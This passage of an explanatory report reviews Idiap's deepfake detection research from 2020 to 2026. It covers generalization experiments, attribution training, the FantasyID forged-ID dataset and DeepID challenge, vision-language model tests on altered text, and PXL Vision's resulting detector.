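In another comparison from 2026, a detector did slightly better than people. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists caught 44.5% of the fakes and recognised 66.9% of the real clips. The detector, D3, caught 73.9% of the fakes and recognised 56.1% of the real clips, so the average of its two scores was about nine points higher. However, the people judged only 22 clips, and neither result would be good enough for a newsroom.

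### Marcel's forecasts

Swissinfo's *How Swiss scientists are trying to spot deepfakes*, published in 2020 while Idiap was taking part in Facebook's challenge, quoted Marcel as saying, "This problem is not going to be solved today." Idiap planned to put more resources into the problem, and that October Biometric Update's *Idiap expanding its ‘Deepfake detection and attribution’ research team* reported that the institute was looking for a PhD student.

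Marcel told Swissinfo that the quality of a fake varied with the manual work that went into it, which fits the wide range of difficulty in the viewing test. He expected forgers would eventually be able to change the entire image, not just the face. His aim was to improve detectors until making a malicious deepfake was no longer worthwhile, rather than to build an infallible detector.

This is a sensible aim for fraud, where a fake that fails earns nothing. It is less suited to pornography, the most common abuse at the time. The same article cites an estimate by the security company Deeptrace that 96% of deepfake videos online in 2019 were pornographic. Such a video can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. A detector could help a website find and remove the video, but would not take away the reason for making it.

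In Swissinfo's 2021 article *How deepfakes are impacting our vision of reality*, Marcel predicted "ultra-realistic deepfakes" that would reproduce anyone's image and voice in real time. He said audio fakes were still a challenge and, according to the article, thought current technology could manipulate only the picture. Voice cloning was already more advanced than that. Mai and colleagues describe a 2019 fraud in which a cloned voice persuaded a company's chief executive to transfer €220,000, and another in Hong Kong in 2020. Marcel may have meant that it was still difficult to combine a convincing voice with a face-swapped video.

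The forecast about real-time deepfakes has largely come true. In tests by Firc and colleagues, volunteers posed as other people in live video sessions. Hasan and colleagues describe VASA-1, which generates a talking face with head movements in real time from a recording of speech. A real-time tool also produced some of the cloned voices in FakeAVCeleb.

Marcel's other forecast, that forgers would be able to change the whole image, came true in the *DF26* videos. People labelled the LTX 2.3 clips made from a starting image as fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they mislabelled real clips (24.0%). These clips were silent, and each five-second video took about three minutes to generate on a powerful graphics processor. Live impersonation and near-perfect realism both exist, but it is less clear that one system can yet combine them, with a matching voice, for anyone a forger chooses.

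Touradj Ebrahimi of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne was more pessimistic in the 2021 article. He estimated that within two to five years machines would be unable to tell real from fake. That has not happened. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on videos from a single current generator, its AUC reached at least 93% on three commercial generators it had not trained on.

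### Public education and independent testing

Marcel and Ebrahimi agreed in 2021 that educating the public was essential. Ebrahimi spoke of teaching children to question what they see online and to think before sharing it. The experiments described here tested whether training helps people spot fakes, not whether it builds these habits, and the results are discouraging. Hashmi and colleagues gave half their participants a note listing typical flaws and found no significant benefit, though everyone in the study already knew that half the videos were fake. Mai and colleagues played examples of synthetic speech to some listeners, which raised their accuracy score by about four points. They also cite an image study in which similar training made people reject more genuine pictures.

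Marcel has continued to speak about the subject, including in *From Face Recognition to Deception* (2025), a talk at a computer vision conference in Honolulu. Idiap is also still working on disinformation, and its *Postdoc Position* advertises a job in audio-visual deepfake detection under Marcel's supervision, as part of a project on democracy and the media.

In May 2026, Marcel gave his *Talk at ID4Africa 2026* in Abidjan to an audience concerned with identity systems. In his slides (Marcel, 2026), he asked how to trust a technology vendor and answered "Testing, testing and testing", by independent laboratories working to international standards. Idiap has an interest in this answer because it runs such a laboratory, as Marcel explained to Marie in *IA générative et deepfakes*, an interview on the website of the identity-verification company IDnow. Still, his 2020 study is a good argument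 for outside testing. A vendor could truthfully have advertised any of the four detectors in that study as almost 100% accurate by AUC, but a customer with Facebook's videos would have got about 73%.

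## Unseen deepfakes and forged identity documents (2021 to 2026)

### DF-Mobio

The poor results on Facebook's videos were a failure of generalization, and Idiap's next papers were about how to fix it. This work did not use Facebook's dataset because of its strict licence, but by 2021 Idiap had a large dataset of its own. *Improving Generalization of Deepfake Detection with Data Farming and Few-Shot Learning*, by Korshunov and Marcel, describes DF-Mobio, which has 14,546 fakes and 31,950 real videos. The real videos come from Mobio, an earlier collection of 152 people talking to a phone or laptop camera, much as they would on a video call.

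The researchers used the same method and GAN code as for DeepfakeTIMIT, again with hand-picked look-alikes. The generated faces measure 256×256 pixels, four times the area of those in DeepfakeTIMIT's higher-quality version. The researchers trained each model for about 24 hours on more than 2,000 frames per person. In the paper's text, the number of pairs is 72, but its table lists 72 swapped identities, which would make 36 pairs if nobody appears twice.

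Idiap has used both datasets to test detectors trained on other material. Because both were made with the same face-swapping program, good results on them are weaker evidence that a detector generalizes than good results on two unrelated kinds of fake.

### More varied training data and a few new examples

Korshunov and Marcel trained Xception and EfficientNet-B4, the two networks from their viewing study, separately on each of five datasets and tested every resulting detector on all five. The datasets were DF-Mobio, Celeb-DF, FaceForensics++, Google's videos and DeeperForensics, which has the same original videos as FaceForensics++ but different fakes. As in the viewing study, they set each detector's threshold to let through 10% of the fakes in validation data from its own training dataset, which imitates how a company would ship a finished detector to a client.

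Their first remedy, "data farming", added variety to the training images. They randomly changed the colour, brightness and compression of the faces. For every genuine face, they also cut a patch of the same size from the background and labelled it genuine. A network trained only on faces may memorise the people in them. Korshunov and Marcel hoped the patches would force it to look for traces of forgery instead.

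The other remedy was few-shot learning, in which the researchers adjusted one layer of the trained network using about 100 seconds of video from the new dataset, half of it real and half fake. Adjusting the first layer worked better than adjusting the last. The table gives Xception's average results when the training and test datasets differed.

| Training images | First layer tuned | AUC | Fakes accepted | Genuine videos flagged |
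|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces only | No | 69.37% | 81.82% | 1.73% |
| Data farming | No | 68.01% | 78.03% | 5.03% |
| Faces only | Yes | 74.47% | 76.74% | 3.13% |
| Data farming | Yes | 70.42% | 68.34% | 7.93% |

The faces-only version accepted 9.14% of fakes on the dataset it was trained on. Korshunov and Marcel recommend using both remedies because together they gave the lowest average of the two error rates, 38.14%. They acknowledge that a detector that accepts 68% of fakes is far from solving the problem.

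For both networks, however, with or without tuning, the average AUC was lower with farmed data than with faces alone. Farming therefore seems to have mostly shifted the scores relative to a badly placed threshold, rather than helping the detector tell real from fake. That shift may still help a client who cannot reset the threshold. Tuning the first layer raised the AUC, so it is the more convincing remedy, though it requires labelled examples of the new fakes.

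The remedies also worsened performance on familiar data. With both in place, Xception flagged 11.81% of the genuine videos from its original dataset as fake, compared with none before. Korshunov and Marcel call the overall loss mild, but that many false alarms would be a serious problem for a service with many honest users.

DF-Mobio was the easiest of the five datasets for detectors trained on other datasets. Even with both remedies, these detectors accepted 47.84% of its fakes, compared with 96.33% for DeeperForensics. One reason may be that Celeb-DF and part of FaceForensics++ come from similar face-swapping software. The researchers rank DF-Mobio second, after FaceForensics++, as a dataset to train on, but this ranking holds only when both remedies are used, and its lead over Celeb-DF is then about half a percentage point.

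### Training a detector to name the type of fake

In *Improving Generalization of Deepfake Detection by Training for Attribution* (Jain, Korshunov and Marcel, 2021), Idiap tried changing the training labels. An ordinary detector learns two classes, real and fake, while an attribution model learns a separate class for each type of deepfake. At test time, any of the fake classes counts as "fake". Different deepfake programs leave different flaws, so putting all deepfakes in one class may make the task harder to learn.

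Jain and colleagues also reported a further improvement from triplet loss, a training rule that works on three images at a time. The network *f* turns each image into a list of numbers. For an image *a*, another image *p* of the same type and an image *n* of a different type, the loss is

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

where *m* is a margin. In an invented example, the squared distance is 0.5 from *a* to *p* and 0.6 from *a* to *n*, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is then 0.1, so training pulls *p* closer and pushes *n* away until the gap reaches 0.2. Over many triplets, each type of fake forms its own cluster.

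A follow-up has the more detailed results. Korshunov, Jain and Marcel (2022), in *Custom attribution loss for improving generalization and interpretability of deepfake detection*, trained Xception on four datasets with nine types of fake between them, then tested it on three others. For the triplet version, a new face took the label of its nearest neighbours among the clusters. These are the AUCs:

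| Training | DF-Mobio | Google's videos | DeepfakeTIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake | 36.90% | 54.01% | 70.54% |
| Type of fake | 75.52% | 87.89% | 84.97% |
| Type of fake, triplet loss | 83.15% | 84.15% | 70.08% |

Attribution helped on all three datasets. Triplet loss helped further only on DF-Mobio, and on DeepfakeTIMIT it wiped out the whole gain.

However, the ordinary detector in this comparison was suspiciously bad. Its AUC was 48.03% on FaceForensics++ and 25.29% on HifiFace, even though it was trained on both. In the data farming study, ordinary Xception detectors averaged 99.53% on their training datasets. Something evidently went wrong when this one was trained on four datasets together, so the benefit of attribution is probably smaller than the table indicates.

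Baxavanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*, cite the 2021 paper and reach the opposite conclusion. They trained five networks on FaceForensics++, both as attribution models and as ordinary detectors. The attribution models did slightly better on that dataset, but the ordinary detectors did consistently better on Celeb-DF and Facebook's videos. The same happened, with a smaller gap, when they trained on ForgeryNet, a larger collection.

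Their scoring may have put attribution at a disadvantage. When an attribution model gives its highest probability to a type of fake, they use that probability as the "fake" score. Suppose a model gives a clip a 10% chance of being real, 30% for one type of fake and 15% for each of four others. The total chance of a fake is 90%, but the clip scores only 0.30. A clip with a 45% chance of being real and 11% for each of five types of fake scores 0.45, so it ranks as more fake than the first. Adding up the probabilities of all the fake classes would avoid this and might narrow the gap.

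Korshunov and colleagues had concluded that attribution models could classify the fakes in unseen datasets by type. In a test that doesn't depend on this scoring, Baxavanakis and colleagues checked whether a model recognises a type it has already learned when the videos come from another dataset. Networks trained on FaceForensics++ classified its "DeepFakes" clips correctly at least about 97% of the time, but the figure for the same type in Celeb-DF was between 3% and 26%. For "FaceSwap" clips in FakeAVCeleb, it was zero for all five networks. FaceForensics++ and FakeAVCeleb may use different programs under that name, but the general pattern suggests that the models learned features of the dataset as well as features of the forgery.

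The gains from triplet loss were also inconsistent. For Efficient ViT, the largest of the five networks, it raised the AUC on Celeb-DF from 55.61% to 61.95% with one way of choosing triplets and lowered it to 51.91% with another. One smaller network learned nothing with it. *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection with Face Foundation Models and Metric Learning* (2025) tries both triplet loss and attribution labels, but the evidence for either as a general remedy is weak.

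### How detectors do on newer material

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, and covers 52 languages. The best open-source video detector, GenConViT, had an AUC of 63% on this material, compared with an average of 96% on four older datasets, including DeepfakeTIMIT. The other two video detectors did no better than guessing.

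Retraining on 60% of the new collection raised GenConViT's AUC to 82% and its accuracy to 75%. Idiap's tuning took the same approach, but with 100 seconds of video instead of about 27 hours. The best commercial video detector was 78% accurate. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would reach at least 90%, but they base this on how often two labellers agreed, and both could be wrong. People tended to submit clips they couldn't judge, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of social media.

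Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. They took large image-recognition networks that other groups had trained on general pictures and adjusted only 0.03% of the parameters, using FaceForensics++ alone. The best version had an average AUC of 91.6% across 14 other datasets released between 2019 and 2025. It scored 79.4% on the newest version of DeepSpeak, from 2025. Neither of Idiap's datasets was among the 14.

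Yermakov and colleagues found that a detector generalizes better if its training data includes the original of every fake. Each fake and its original share a person and a background, so the detector has to find traces of the forgery itself. DeepfakeTIMIT also pairs fakes with their originals. Yermakov and colleagues also found that training on the varied fakes of 2019 often worked better than training only on those of 2025.

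The two studies are compatible, because the 14 datasets are academic collections, mostly of altered faces. Fakes in circulation also include altered objects, a single false face in a crowd and entirely synthetic scenes. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ did poorly on the fully generated clips of *DF26*. Detectors have become much better at recognising unfamiliar face swaps since 2021, but this improvement does not extend to everything that people now call a deepfake.

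### The move to identity checks

Idiap's publication list includes a 2023 paper on audio-visual deepfakes. In 2024 the institute began a project with PXL Vision on identity checks. Banks and other companies let new customers photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software compares the two. A forger can hold a false document up to the camera or use an injection attack, which bypasses the camera and submits an altered image file.

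Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, funded the project. PXL Vision (2024) announced it as an 18-month effort to bring the world's first robust solution to market. Idiap's *Robust anti-fraud algorithms against malicious AI-generated face images and travel documents* lists it as a 22-month project, from February 2024 to November 2025, covering both documents and selfie videos.

The researchers needed forged documents to study, but the law restricts tampering with official ones and publishing personal data. Earlier public datasets often started from specimen documents with the word "specimen" digitally removed, so even their "genuine" images were altered. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) instead invented 362 cards in 13 designs and ten languages, with real people's faces and made-up personal details. They printed the cards on plastic and captured each with two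 phones and an office scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images.

The forged images were made by swapping faces and rewriting text, such as names and dates, in the captured images. The training and validation part has 786 genuine and 1,572 forged images, and the test part has 300 genuine and 1,085 forged. Most of the test forgeries are new alterations of cards from the training part, and the rest use other cards.

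Korshunov and colleagues tested four existing detectors without retraining them. They set each threshold so that 10% of the validation forgeries passed.

| Detector | Genuine cards rejected | Forgeries accepted | AUC, altered text | AUC, swapped faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 62.0% | 4.9% | 99.5–99.9% | 55.8% |
| MMFusion | 47.7% | 4.0% | 99.1–99.8% | 61.5% |
| UniFD | 92.7% | 8.3% | 43.5–54.3% | 48.4% |
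| FatFormer | 92.3% | 6.5% | 42.3–57.6% | 43.6% |

Only MMFusion rejected close to 50% of genuine cards, although the abstract gives that figure "across the board". TruFor and MMFusion separated altered text from genuine cards almost perfectly, yet rejected about half of the genuine cards or more, because the threshold set on the validation cards was much too strict for the test cards. Recalibration could fix that, but it would not help with swapped faces, where both were only slightly better than guessing. The researchers think swapped faces are harder to detect because the face-swapping tool blurs its edges, while the text edits leave a cut-and-paste edge. UniFD and FatFormer are built to detect wholly generated images and shrink the picture first, which destroys small traces.

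### The DeepID challenge

FantasyID became the training data for DeepID, a public contest at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 teams submitted detectors. The organisers ran these on the FantasyID test cards and on a private set that the teams never saw, made up of 20,000 images of real identity documents from PXL Vision, with forged versions.

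They ranked the detectors by F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of a detector's positive answers that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases it finds) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). The private documents counted for 70% of the total. Six teams beat TruFor, the baseline:

| Team | FantasyID | Real documents | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
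| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.712 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.709 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight, from Sun Yat-sen University in China, also won a second track on marking the altered pixels, scoring 0.737 against the baseline's 0.616. Its near-perfect score on FantasyID fell to 0.719 on real documents, another example of a detector generalizing poorly to new data. UAM-Biometrics, from Madrid and Budapest, had the worst FantasyID score in the table but the best score on real documents, so a bank choosing a detector would have good reason to prefer it. It would have won if real documents had counted for more than about 82% of the total.

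The Sunlight team also noticed that the genuine images in the dataset had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones 75, so a detector could separate them by measuring compression. The team recompressed its training images at random qualities, which should have made this shortcut less useful. If the FantasyID test images differ in the same way, high scores on them may overstate how well a detector finds forgeries. This matters beyond the contest because other work, such as *TwoHead-SwinFPN* (2026), has begun to build on the dataset.

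The third-placed entrant, AG, was Anjith George of Idiap, a colleague of the organisers. The paper lists his affiliation, and he trained on the public data, but an outside organiser would still have been preferable.

### Language models on altered text

In *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models*, Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues (2025) tested whether general AI models that accept images could detect altered text in a picture. They used 1,572 FantasyID images, half of them forged, and 2,238 images from OSTF, a set of everyday photographs containing text. The instructions for FantasyID had to explain that the cards were artificial, since a model might otherwise reasonably label them all fake. Each reported score is the average of the F1 scores for genuine and altered images.

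| Model | FantasyID | OSTF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high resolution | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| TruFor, high resolution | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, low resolution | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| FakeShield | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| SIDA | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Resolution mattered a great deal on the cards, where an altered date covers very few pixels. FakeShield and SIDA are language models that other groups had trained to find manipulated images, but those images rarely involved text. Vidit and colleagues write that both did worse than all the general models, but FakeShield did beat Llama on FantasyID. The GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models.

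### The finished detector

In February 2026, PXL Vision announced that the project was complete and that its detector was available to all customers. The company says the detector recognises swapped faces, real faces with altered expressions, and faces of people who do not exist. Marcel said the result had exceeded the team's initial expectation. The announcement contains no test figures.

In its product sheet *PXL Deepfake Detector*, PXL Vision claims that more than 99.5% of genuine users pass on its own benchmark, and that it has tested the detector against more than 60 deepfake tools. Neither figure measures how many fakes the detector catches, since a detector that accepted everyone would pass 100% of genuine users. The DeepID scores don't measure this either, because they cover other teams' systems on altered documents, while the sheet describes a product optimised for selfies.

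Idiap is now extending this work to voices. In March 2026, Idiap (2026) announced a grant for its researcher Ajinkya Kulkarni to develop an audio deepfake detector that runs on phones and laptops and in browsers, so people can check a suspicious recording on their own device.
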